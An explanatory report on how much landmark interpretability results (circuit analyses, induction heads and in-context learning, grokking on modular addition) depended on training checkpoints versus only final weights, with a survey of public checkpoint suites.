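# Which landmark interpretability results used training history and which used only final weights

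## What counts as using training history

Interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its insides. A network begins as a collection of random numbers, and training adjusts them step by step until the network does its task well. Most researchers examine only the final numbers, but others also examine copies saved during training. The field's best-known results differ considerably in how much they depend on these copies. This affects what each result can establish, because a finished network contains no dated record of how its parts formed.

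### The parts of a language model

A network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts to lower the loss, a measure of prediction error. A language model's loss is high when it gives little probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. Activations are the numbers the network computes from its weights for a particular input, so they change from input to input even when the weights stay the same. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training. A run's training history is its sequence of checkpoints, and its final weights are the weights at the end of the run.

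Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. A layer adds its output to the list instead of overwriting it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ (leaving out a rescaling step) as

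$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting list. $\text{Attn}_k$ is the combined output of the attention heads in layer $k$, the components that move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. $\text{MLP}_k$ is the output of that layer's multilayer perceptron, a block that transforms the information at each position separately. Since the whole thing is a sum, a researcher can take out one component's contribution and measure what changes.

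A feature is a direction in the activations that represents something recognisable, such as the colour blue. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given fact from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. To test for use, researchers ablate a component, which means removing its contribution or replacing it with an average, and see whether the behaviour gets worse.

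Patching is a more targeted version, in which the researcher replaces an activation with one from another input. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) ran models on "The keys on the cabinet", where the correct next word is "are", and patched in activations from "The key on the cabinet", where it is "is". If a researcher can do this to everything outside a proposed circuit and the model still gives "are" the higher score, the circuit is faithful. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance, considering circuits with up to 5% of the model's connections. For tasks with one right and one wrong answer, researchers usually measure performance by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one.

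All of these tools need only a single set of weights, though a researcher who has a training history can apply them to every checkpoint.

### The deletion test

This report classifies a claim's use of training history by whether the paper would still support the claim without the checkpoints before the last one and every number and graph that came from them. Those checkpoints are essential if the claim would fail without them, corroborating if it would stand on weaker evidence, and unused if nothing would change.

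Each grade applies to a single claim, so one paper can receive several. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released a family of language models along with their training data and checkpoints. One of its case studies compared a model's accuracy on a task with how often the relevant terms occur in its training data. The two were correlated in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, a finding that requires only the finished models and a count of the terms in the training data. But the correlation was absent from checkpoints before step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training, and finding that out required the checkpoints.

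In a corroborating case, Tigges and colleagues studied how models complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Successor heads, which are attention heads that raise the score of the next item in a sequence ("Friday" after "Thursday"), do part of this task. Patching can show that such heads belong to the circuit of a finished model. Checkpoints also showed that the heads emerged at about the time the models learned the task, which strengthens the case that the heads are responsible for it. This support is not overwhelming, because the heads' successor behaviour later weakened while performance held up. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads might have come to do the task, each with a larger effect.

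Much of the variation in grades comes from the kind of question a claim answers. Final weights are often enough to show what a model computes. Finding out when the computation arose requires checkpoints from the training run, almost by definition. Why it arose is the hardest question, because checkpoints can show that one thing came before another, but establishing a cause usually takes an intervention in training. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop, said that most interpretability work deals with how a model works, while she wants to know why it works that way. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) similarly complain in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that most circuit studies cover a single model and often a single checkpoint, and describe a computation without accounting for its development.

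Even when researchers want to know how a mechanism formed, they often start by working out what it is. Barez and colleagues describe progress measures, quantities that rise gradually as a mechanism forms inside a network. Researchers typically work out the mechanism in the finished model, derive the measure from it, and then compute the measure at earlier checkpoints. Without those checkpoints, they could still describe the mechanism but not when it formed.

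### Why ablation cannot date an ability

An invented example makes the gap between "what" and "why" easier to see. Suppose a small language model can supply the right closing bracket for any of four kinds of opening bracket, and researchers find an attention head in the finished model that seems to do the work. They ablate it, and accuracy falls from 98% to 25%, no better than guessing. The head is necessary for the ability in the finished model. It is tempting to go on and say that the model gained the ability because the head formed. But two quite different training runs could end in exactly this state:

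| Training step | Run A, intact | Run A, head ablated | Run B, intact | Run B, head ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3,000 | 96% | 25% | 96% | 96% |
| 9,000 | 98% | 25% | 97% | 60% |
| 20,000 (end) | 98% | 25% | 98% | 25% |

In run A, the head and the ability appeared together. In run B, an MLP layer matched the brackets at step 3,000, and the head took over later as the MLP's contribution faded. Because the final rows are identical, ablation can distinguish the runs at step 3,000 but not at the end of training.

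Even run A does not prove that the head's formation produced the ability. Some other change, say in how the model represents brackets at the input, might have made it possible for any of several components to do the job, and this head happened to form first. To find out, the researchers would have to retrain the model while blocking the head, and see whether the ability appeared late, never, or on time through another mechanism. Barez and colleagues make the same point about induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Ablating an induction head in the final model shows that the behaviour depends on it at that checkpoint, but not whether its formation caused the ability to develop.

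Saphra also worries about the ablation result itself, because removing a component that interacts strongly with the rest of the network may do damage for reasons other than the one the researcher has in mind.

### Evidence that resembles training history

Several common kinds of evidence involve training in some way without drawing on checkpoints from within a run.

A randomly initialised control is a network with the same design but no training. If a method finds the same structure there, training did not produce it. This check matters because, according to Biderman and colleagues' 2026 paper, other researchers have obtained plausible-looking interpretations of untrained networks from sparse autoencoders, a tool for extracting features, and from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that influence an output. Pythia's checkpoint for step 0 is a random initialisation, so it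 can serve as a control or as the start of a training history. Researchers who use it only as a control can tell that something changed between the start and end of training, but not when.

Another is a set of runs with different random seeds. The seed determines the starting weights and, in many set-ups, the order of the data. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained 45 new Pythia models, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes. On multiple-choice questions, the answers of models with different seeds agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), yet the main phases of learning occurred at similar points in nearly every run. Two runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters, were outliers, with sudden spikes in the loss. Comparing seeds can help show whether a finding holds beyond one model,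 even using only final weights. The earlier MultiBERTs release contained 25 finished models with different seeds, but only five of the runs had intermediate checkpoints, 28 each.

A retraining experiment, which trains a model again with one thing changed, usually gives the strongest evidence about causes. In *Pythia*, Biderman and colleagues retrained the last 7% and the last 21% of some runs with most masculine pronouns in the data switched to feminine ones, and this reduced gender bias on a targeted benchmark. Resuming from a saved checkpoint saves computation, but the evidence is the difference between two finished models, which a researcher with enough computing power could get by training both from scratch. The deletion test therefore excludes only checkpoints used as evidence and allows an experiment to start from one.

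Comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning cause the most confusion, partly because of the word "checkpoint". *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, lists 21 "checkpoints", which are three released stages for each of seven model lineages: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning on example responses, and the model after further training with methods such as reinforcement learning. Each stage is the end point of a training run, so comparing them shows what fine-tuning changed overall but not the order in which changes happened within a run. To count as using fine-tuning history, a study would need copies saved partway through fine-tuning, even if the base model is regarded as step 0.

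Knowledge of the training data is another separate category, because a researcher can compare the passages a finished model has memorised with the order of its training data without opening an earlier checkpoint. Pythia's developers published the exact order in which the models received their data, and used it to test whether a passage's position affects how likely a model is to memorise it. They found no effect. Biderman and colleagues reported in 2026 that later studies with better methods did find one, with models more likely to memorise passages that appeared later in training.

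### Which models have public checkpoints

Researchers can add training history that a paper left out only if the model's developers saved and released checkpoints. Pythia is still the standard resource. Its 16 original models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. One model of each size was trained on the full dataset and the other on a version with near-duplicates removed. Each model has 154 checkpoints, which are closest together at the start of training. Before Pythia, Stanford CRFM (2021), a research centre, had trained ten models to the design of OpenAI's GPT-2 and saved 610 checkpoints for each. The full set took up 22 terabytes, and at first the centre put only a small part of it online. Stanford CRFM's *Download Models* now gives instructions for downloading individual checkpoints from a public repository.

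Where checkpoints fall in training matters more than how many there are. According to Barez and colleagues, induction heads formed roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training in the models from the original study. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used 17 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, starting at 4.2 billion tokens, and 15 of Apertus-8B, starting at 210 billion. If induction heads form on a similar schedule in Apertus, its earliest public checkpoint is far too late to show them forming. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how the output layer develops, needed several checkpoints around step 1,000, so it used Pythia and OLMo-2 and rejected several other suites whose early checkpoints were missing or too sparse.

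Even so, more training history has become available. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models in full, promised access to every stage, checkpoint and dataset behind Olmo 3 in its 2025 announcement, *Olmo 3*. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared the order in which skills emerge across OLMo-2, Olmo 3, Pythia, and the LLM360 project's Amber and Crystal. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) presents the newest suite as Pythia's approach applied to a newer generation of models.

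| Models | Sizes (parameters) | Public checkpoints | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M–12B | 154 per model: steps 0, 1, 2, 4 … 512, then every 1,000 to 143,000 | Biderman and colleagues (2023) |
| PolyPythias | 14M–410M | about 7,000 over 45 runs | van der Wal and colleagues |
| Stanford GPT-2 | 124M, 355M | 610 saved per run, ten runs | Stanford CRFM |
| Olmo 3 | 7B | about every 4 billion tokens; none between steps 0 and 1,000 | *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*; *Learning to Read Out* |
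| Olmicro | 275M–2.7B | 1,707 over five models, mostly every 1,000 steps | Ai2 |
| LLM360 Amber | 7B | 360, numbered in sequence instead of by training step | *Learning to Read Out* |
| Apertus | 8B | about every 210 billion tokens | *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* |
| TinyLlama | 1.1B | first after 10 billion tokens | *Learning to Read Out* |
| SmolLM3 | 3B | about every 94 billion tokens | *Learning to Read Out* |

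OpenAI's original GPT-2 has no public training history. The survey of model suites in *Pythia* lists only one checkpoint for it, the finished model. This limits interpretability research because much of the work on circuits used the smallest GPT-2. The Stanford runs partly help. They share GPT-2's basic design but started from different random weights and were trained on an open dataset, so researchers can look for the same kind of circuit in them but can't observe how the original circuit formed.

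Outsiders usually lack even the final weights of closed commercial models. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies that do grant some internal access rarely share intermediate checkpoints, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer.

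## Induction heads and in-context learning

Research on induction heads began with two papers from Anthropic. The first, from December 2021, used the weights of a trained model to explain how the heads work. The second, published in March 2022 by much the same team, used checkpoints saved during training to argue that the heads account for most of a language model's ability to learn from its context. The explanation of the mechanism has held up well, but later experiments have narrowed the claim about in-context learning.

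### How two heads continue a pattern

When a token A reappears in a text, an induction head raises the probability of the token B that followed it earlier. For example, the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* mentions "Mrs Dursley", so at the next "Mrs" an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely.

At every position, an attention head computes three lists of numbers from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current position's query by each earlier position's key, entry by entry, and adds up the results, so a close match gives a high total. It converts these totals into weights that sum to 1, which determine how much it takes from each position. The head then multiplies each value, which holds the information to be moved, by its position's weight and writes the sum into the stream.

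On the sequence A B … A, two heads in different layers work together:

1. At B, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one position back and copies the identity of A into B's residual stream. The stream at B now holds both the current token and the one before it.
2. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer forms a query that represents A. It builds its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, so each position's key represents the token before that position. The key at B matches the query, and the head attends to B.
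3. The induction head copies the identity of B to the current position, which raises B's score as the next token.

The shift by one position matters because a head that only searched for earlier copies of A would find A itself, which doesn't help predict B. A single layer of attention can't make the shift, because its scores depend only on the two tokens it compares and not on the tokens before them.

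Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found this mechanism in a trained two-layer model that had attention heads but no MLPs. That simplification let them multiply out the weight matrices and follow individual paths through the model. To find which heads worked together, they measured how strongly each second-layer head read from what each first-layer head wrote. For keys, the measure was

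$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}$$

where $h_1$ is the earlier head and $h_2$ the later one. $W_{OV}$ determines what a head moves, $W_{QK}$ determines where it looks, and the double bars measure the overall size of a matrix. After subtracting the value expected of random matrices, they found that one first-layer head stood out. It attended mainly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads built their keys from its output.

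They then ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with such a sequence, but the second-layer heads still attended to the token that had come next in the earlier copies. The weights were consistent with this behavior. A matrix that copies tokens should have mostly positive eigenvalues, meaning roughly that groups of tokens raise their own scores, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In the induction heads, the eigenvalues of both the matching and copying matrices were strongly positive.

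Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, later reported a bug in the code behind the diagram of which heads worked together. The corrected diagram kept the connection to the previous-token head, but it showed that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-head account is therefore a minimal version of what the model does.

Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism of induction heads without using training history. They reported that induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers, which can also be shown by comparing finished models.

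### The claim about in-context learning

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers. They counted heads that match and copy approximately as induction heads, so that a passage resembling A B could help predict what follows A. They called their evidence preliminary and indirect.

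In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions that comes from earlier text in the same input, without any change to the weights. One way to measure it is few-shot accuracy: researchers put a few worked examples in the input and test the model on a new case. Olsson and colleagues chose a broader measure, the in-context learning score:

$$\text{score} = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

Here $L_n$ is the average loss on the $n$th token of a text. A more negative score means more in-context learning, though researchers usually quote the size of the drop. If the loss falls by 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th, comparing geometric means.

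To count as an induction head, a head had to pass two tests on repeated random tokens. It had to attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one, which is prefix matching, and it had to raise that token's score, which is copying. For $s$ random tokens shown twice, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, write a head's prefix-matching score as

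$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\,i+1}$$

where $A_{s+i,\,i+1}$ is the attention that the second copy of token $i$ gives to the token that came after the first copy. A score of 1 would mean that the head put all its attention in the right place.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, each from a single training run. The small models had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and 200 checkpoints each. Six full-scale models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The table lists their six arguments that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning, how strong they considered each argument, and what role checkpoints played in each.

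| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | Medium | Medium | Medium | Essential |
| Co-perturbation | Medium | Medium | Weak | Essential for the change in timing, otherwise unused |
| Ablation | Strong | Medium | No evidence | Corroborating |
| Generality | No evidence | No evidence | Plausibility | Unused |
| Mechanistic plausibility | Weak | No evidence | No evidence | Unused |
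| Continuity across scale | No evidence | No evidence | Analogy | Corroborating |

### The phase change

The argument linking induction heads to in-context learning starts with their timing. In models with more than one layer, both appeared roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. In-context learning rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there until the end of training. The loss curve showed a small bump in the same window, where loss briefly fell faster. The one-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues called the transition a phase change.

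The predictions changed as one would expect from a mechanism that copies patterns. After the phase change, a model was better at predicting the last token of "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared in the passage. It did worse on the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

This argument requires checkpoints. A finished model would still have induction heads and an in-context learning score of about 0.4 nats, but its weights wouldn't show that the two appeared at the same point in training.

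Even with checkpoints, the timing is much less precise for large models. The largest full-scale model had only 14 snapshots and the others had 15, with the number of training steps doubling from one snapshot to the next. The four smallest full-scale models therefore had only one snapshot inside the 2.5-to-5-billion-token window, at about 4.3 billion tokens.

There could also be a shared cause. The transition may be when a model first learns to combine the work of different layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. Olsson and colleagues ruled out most scheduled changes to the training settings as an explanation, and they saw the same pattern in small models trained on a second dataset. However, one scheduled change overlapped with the transition in the small models. Their learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, and they went through the transition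 at about 1 to 3 billion.

The flat score after the phase change is also hard to interpret. A model's loss on the 50th token keeps falling during training, so maintaining a 0.4-nat gap probably gets harder, and other mechanisms may contribute. Olsson and colleagues were therefore more confident that induction heads dominated in-context learning at the phase change than at the end of training.

### The smeared-key experiment

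To go beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads were easier to form, and trained the models again. For each head $h$ they replaced the usual key at position $j$ with a blend of that key and the one before it:

$$\tilde{k}_j^h = \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\right)k_{j-1}^h$$

Training adjusts $\alpha^h$ like any other weight, and $\sigma$ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. When $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ is close to 0, a position's key describes the preceding token. This information normally comes from a previous-token head, so an induction head no longer needs an earlier layer.

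If induction heads drive the phase change, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through it, and a two-layer model should go through it early. Both predictions held, while an ordinary one-layer model trained the same way showed no phase change.

The smeared-key experiment tests more than co-occurrence does because it can separate induction heads from one suspected shared cause, a general ability to combine layers. If that ability were the real cause, smeared keys should not have helped a one-layer model. Some ambiguity remains because smearing gives every head access to the preceding token, which might help mechanisms other than induction. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, which leaves open what else large models use. They presented only one- and two-layer smeared-key models.

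Comparing finished models is enough to show that smeared keys gave the one-layer model an ability its ordinary counterpart lacked, but checkpoints are needed to show that the two-layer model acquired it earlier.

### Evidence from ablation and from the heads themselves

Ablation provided the strongest evidence. Olsson and colleagues ran a small model once and saved all its attention weights. They then ran it again with one head's output set to zero, reusing the saved weights so that later heads attended to the same positions as before. They repeated this procedure throughout training, for a total of more than 50,000 head ablations.

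In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Ablating heads in the finished models would have been enough to show this for those models. The checkpoints also showed that it was true from the start of the phase change onwards, and that removing an induction head partly reversed the phase change's effect on predictions.

The result is less clear for models with MLPs. Saphra's concern about ablation applies here, because an MLP may depend on a head's output in complicated ways. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in Pythia's 70-million-parameter model, ablating the top induction head reduced a score for in-context copying by 1.41, while ablating the MLP in the same layer reduced it by 2.16. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the full-scale models, because the compute needed for a full set grows faster than the size of the model.

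For large models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" offers a handful of examples, all from a finished model. It describes three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that passed the tests for literal induction, two of which also did something more abstract. One helped translate between English, French and German by attending to the word that came next in the other language. The other worked on lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At the colon, this head directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right category. These heads show that induction can be more general than copying, but three chosen examples are little evidence of how much in-context learning works this way.

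The argument from mechanism also needs only final weights. A head that finds similar earlier cases and copies what came next should do better as the text grows and provides more cases, so it must contribute to the in-context learning score, though this argument doesn't establish how much. In a test of the mechanism that accompanies the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced the previous-token head's attention in a two-layer model with an exact rule and recovered 99% of the loss that ablating the head had caused. A simple rule for the induction head recovered about 65%, and letting it match two preceding tokens recovered a further 10%. The textbook description therefore fits the previous-token head closely but misses part of what the induction head does.

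Heads can also produce the same behaviour in different ways. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a version that uses token positions, in which an earlier head finds the previous A and copies its position to the current token, and the induction head then attends to the token after that position. The behavioural tests do not distinguish between versions.

The last argument extends these findings to large models by analogy. Small and large models alike went through a phase change, formed induction heads and ended with about the same in-context learning score, so the simplest explanation is that they use the same mechanism. Without checkpoints, the similarity of the finished models would still support this argument, but less strongly. But large models have many more heads, and other kinds of cooperation between heads could develop during the same phase change and account for more of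 their in-context learning.

### What makes the phase change abrupt

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, pointed out that mechanistic studies of checkpoints had provided only correlational evidence about how circuits form. They instead used clamping, which fixes chosen activations throughout training so that the model has part of a circuit from the start and the rest has to develop around it.

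The experiment used a two-layer attention-only model and a simple task. Each input showed two images of handwritten characters with labels, followed by a third image from the same class as one of the first two. Because the labels changed at random between inputs, the model could succeed only by finding the matching image and copying its label. Accuracy stalled at about 50% while the model guessed between the two labels present, then rose abruptly to nearly 100% as induction heads formed.

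A toy model suggested why learning might stall and then speed up. Suppose that training has to find three lists of numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and that the loss depends on their product:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a_i^{*}\,b_j^{*}\,c_k^{*} - a_i\,b_j\,c_k\right)^2$$

The starred values are the targets. While all three lists are near zero, improving any one barely affects the product, so progress is slow. As each list grows, improving the others has more effect, so learning speeds up. If two of the lists are already correct, the third improves smoothly from the start.

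Singh and colleagues trained a model with a single induction head while clamping parts of its computation, which means supplying the correct result instead of making the model learn it. Without clamping, the phase change lasted about 200,000 training iterations. It shrank to about 75,000 when they supplied everything the first layer does, and disappeared when they supplied the whole matching operation, with the model learning to copy smoothly. They concluded that three parts have to develop together: carrying the previous token forward, matching queries to keys, and copying the answer. Adding image classes slowed matching, and adding labels slowed copying.

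This evidence about why the transition is abrupt comes from the shape of the loss curves during training, which finished models do not preserve. It is weaker evidence of how much in-context learning in language models depends on induction, because Singh and colleagues chose a task that an induction circuit can solve.

Ablating one head at a time can make an important head look dispensable. Removing the strongest induction head from the finished model lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the others made up for it. Yet that head could reach 98% accuracy with every other second-layer head switched off.

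Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that in-context learning can appear during training and then fade if training goes on long enough. A researcher with only the final weights of such a run could easily conclude that the model had never had the ability. The flat score that Olsson and colleagues observed is therefore not a general rule, though the 2023 finding came from a synthetic task, not ordinary language modelling.

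### Few-shot learning and function vector heads

The biggest challenge to the broader claim came from measuring in-context learning differently. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding it to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without examples.

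To find the heads that carry these vectors, Yin and Steinhardt gave a model examples with the answers shuffled, so they no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The top 2% of heads on this test barely overlapped with the top 2% of induction heads, and in seven of the 12 models there was no overlap.

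Heads' induction scores and function vector scores were correlated, so ablating the strongest induction heads could also remove heads that contributed to function vectors. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but kept the top function vector heads, few-shot accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell about as little as when they ablated random heads. Ablating function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

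The pattern reversed on the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models larger than 345 million parameters, this difference depended more on induction heads, by a margin that narrowed as models grew. Much of the apparent contradiction therefore comes from using "in-context learning" to mean both predicting later tokens in ordinary text and learning a task from examples. Induction heads matter for the first, but this does not make them the main mechanism for the second.

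The division varies by architecture. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared a standard model with models that gain layers during training and models that reuse layers. In all three, ablating function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than ablating induction heads did. But the grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the standard one did, both for few-shot learning and for predicting later tokens.

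All these comparisons needed only finished models. Yin and Steinhardt also ran an analysis that required training history, using eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads emerged at around step 1,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function vector scores rose, and no head shifted in the opposite direction.

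Yin and Steinhardt offered two explanations. Induction might be a stepping stone, a simpler mechanism that helps a model develop a better one and is then replaced by it. Alternatively, these heads might combine induction with other functions, so that their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. They favoured the first explanation, partly because function vector heads with low induction scores matter a great deal, which the second doesn't easily account for. Some function vector heads never had high induction scores, though, so induction can't be a necessary stage for every head. Testing whether it helps at all would require retraining.

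### Training with less induction

Şahin and colleagues ran a retraining experiment of this kind on a billion-parameter model. They used Pythia's design and training data, but whenever a pair of adjacent tokens had already occurred in the text, they left the second token of the repeated pair out of the loss. An induction head could have predicted that token, so this removed much of the reward for learning to copy. The method, named HAPAX after the term for a word that occurs only once, excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss.

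By the end of training, HAPAX's accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% lower than the normally trained model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the normal model, and the abrupt transition disappeared. Şahin and colleagues also trained a control that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. At step 5,000, the control repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for HAPAX. Losing a third of the training signal therefore doesn't explain HAPAX's impaired copying.

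They then tested 34 few-shot tasks that require the model to produce an answer itself, such as giving "Cairo" for Egypt after examples pairing Greece with Athens and China with Beijing. Average accuracy was 19.5% for HAPAX and 20.6% for the normal model. In some tasks, the right answer could appear among the examples by chance. When the researchers excluded those cases, HAPAX scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%, and the two models began to gain the ability at about the same time. Function vector heads still developed in HAPAX and still mattered for the tasks.

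In the normal model, the in-context learning score improved suddenly, as Olsson and colleagues had found. When Şahin and colleagues restricted the score to tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden improvement vanished and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. The phase change therefore seems to mark when the model learns to copy, more than when it learns to use context in general.

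HAPAX weakens the stepping-stone explanation without ruling it out, because some prefix matching survived and a little might be enough. The main comparison used one random seed, but two more seeds trained on different hardware and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. Accuracy was also low on many tasks, especially translation, so larger models might behave differently on harder tasks.

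*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples contributed most to induction heads and then altered the data. Highly repetitive text, much of it LaTeX and XML, made the heads form faster. Interventions that strengthened the heads also improved in-context learning, and those that weakened them made it worse. The paper presents these results as causal support for Olsson and colleagues' original claim.

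The two retraining results are compatible if the in-context learning that changed with the heads was mostly copying. Repetitive data may also improve a model's use of context without involving induction heads, since changing the data affects the whole network. HAPAX has a similar weakness, because changing the loss affects more than one kind of head. A more direct test would block induction heads while a language model trains, and measure copying and few-shot accuracy separately. Singh and colleagues controlled parts of the circuit in a similar way in their small model.

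## Grokking on modular addition

Grokking is delayed generalisation, in which a neural network fits its training examples early but does well on new examples only much later. Alethea Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in small transformers trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic. Test accuracy barely changes for thousands of steps and then rises sharply. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the rule that one finished network used, then looked for it at earlier checkpoints. They found that the rule had been forming for most of the time that test accuracy was flat.

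### The task and the network

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, as the hours on a clock do at 12. Nanda and colleagues used 113, so 50 + 80 comes to 17, the remainder after dividing 130 by 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

Training lasted 40,000 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training set and, in this case, one update of the weights. Training also used weight decay with a strength of 1. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so large weights remain only where they reduce the loss.

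Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation, or grokking, occurred in networks trained on 30% to 50% of the pairs, and it came sooner with more data. Networks trained on 10% or 20% had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs, while those trained on 60% or more generalised without delay. The networks that generalised immediately used the same algorithm as the ones that grokked, so only measurements made during training can show whether a network grokked.

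### Addition by rotation

The network turns numbers into angles. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ corresponds to the angle $w_k a$, where

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

With $k=1$, the numbers 0 to 112 go around a circle once, and with $k=14$ they go around 14 times. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. This also handles the wrap-around at 113, because a full turn leads back to the starting point.

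The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it adds angles using trigonometric identities:

1. The embedding matrix, which gives each input token its starting list of numbers, supplies $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply and combine these to get the angle of the sum. With $x$ for $w_k a$ and $y$ for $w_k b$, so that $x+y$ is $w_k(a+b)$, the identities are:

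$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y$$

3. The output weights compare the sum with every candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

4. The network adds up the results for several frequencies, and the total is the score, or logit, for $c$.

The second step is the hard one because it multiplies a number that depends on $a$ by a number that depends on $b$. An attention head can do this because it multiplies the information it moves by an attention weight, and both can depend on the inputs. Two of the four heads computed such products, while the other two mainly made the embeddings larger. The third step is easier because $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are fixed for each answer $c$, so the network can store them in its weights.

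Nanda and colleagues found that their main network used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows the cosines for 50 + 80 at three candidate answers, with all frequencies weighted equally.

| Frequency $k$ | Answer 17 (correct) | Answer 18 | Answer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
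| **Total** | **5** | **−1.97** | **1.40** |

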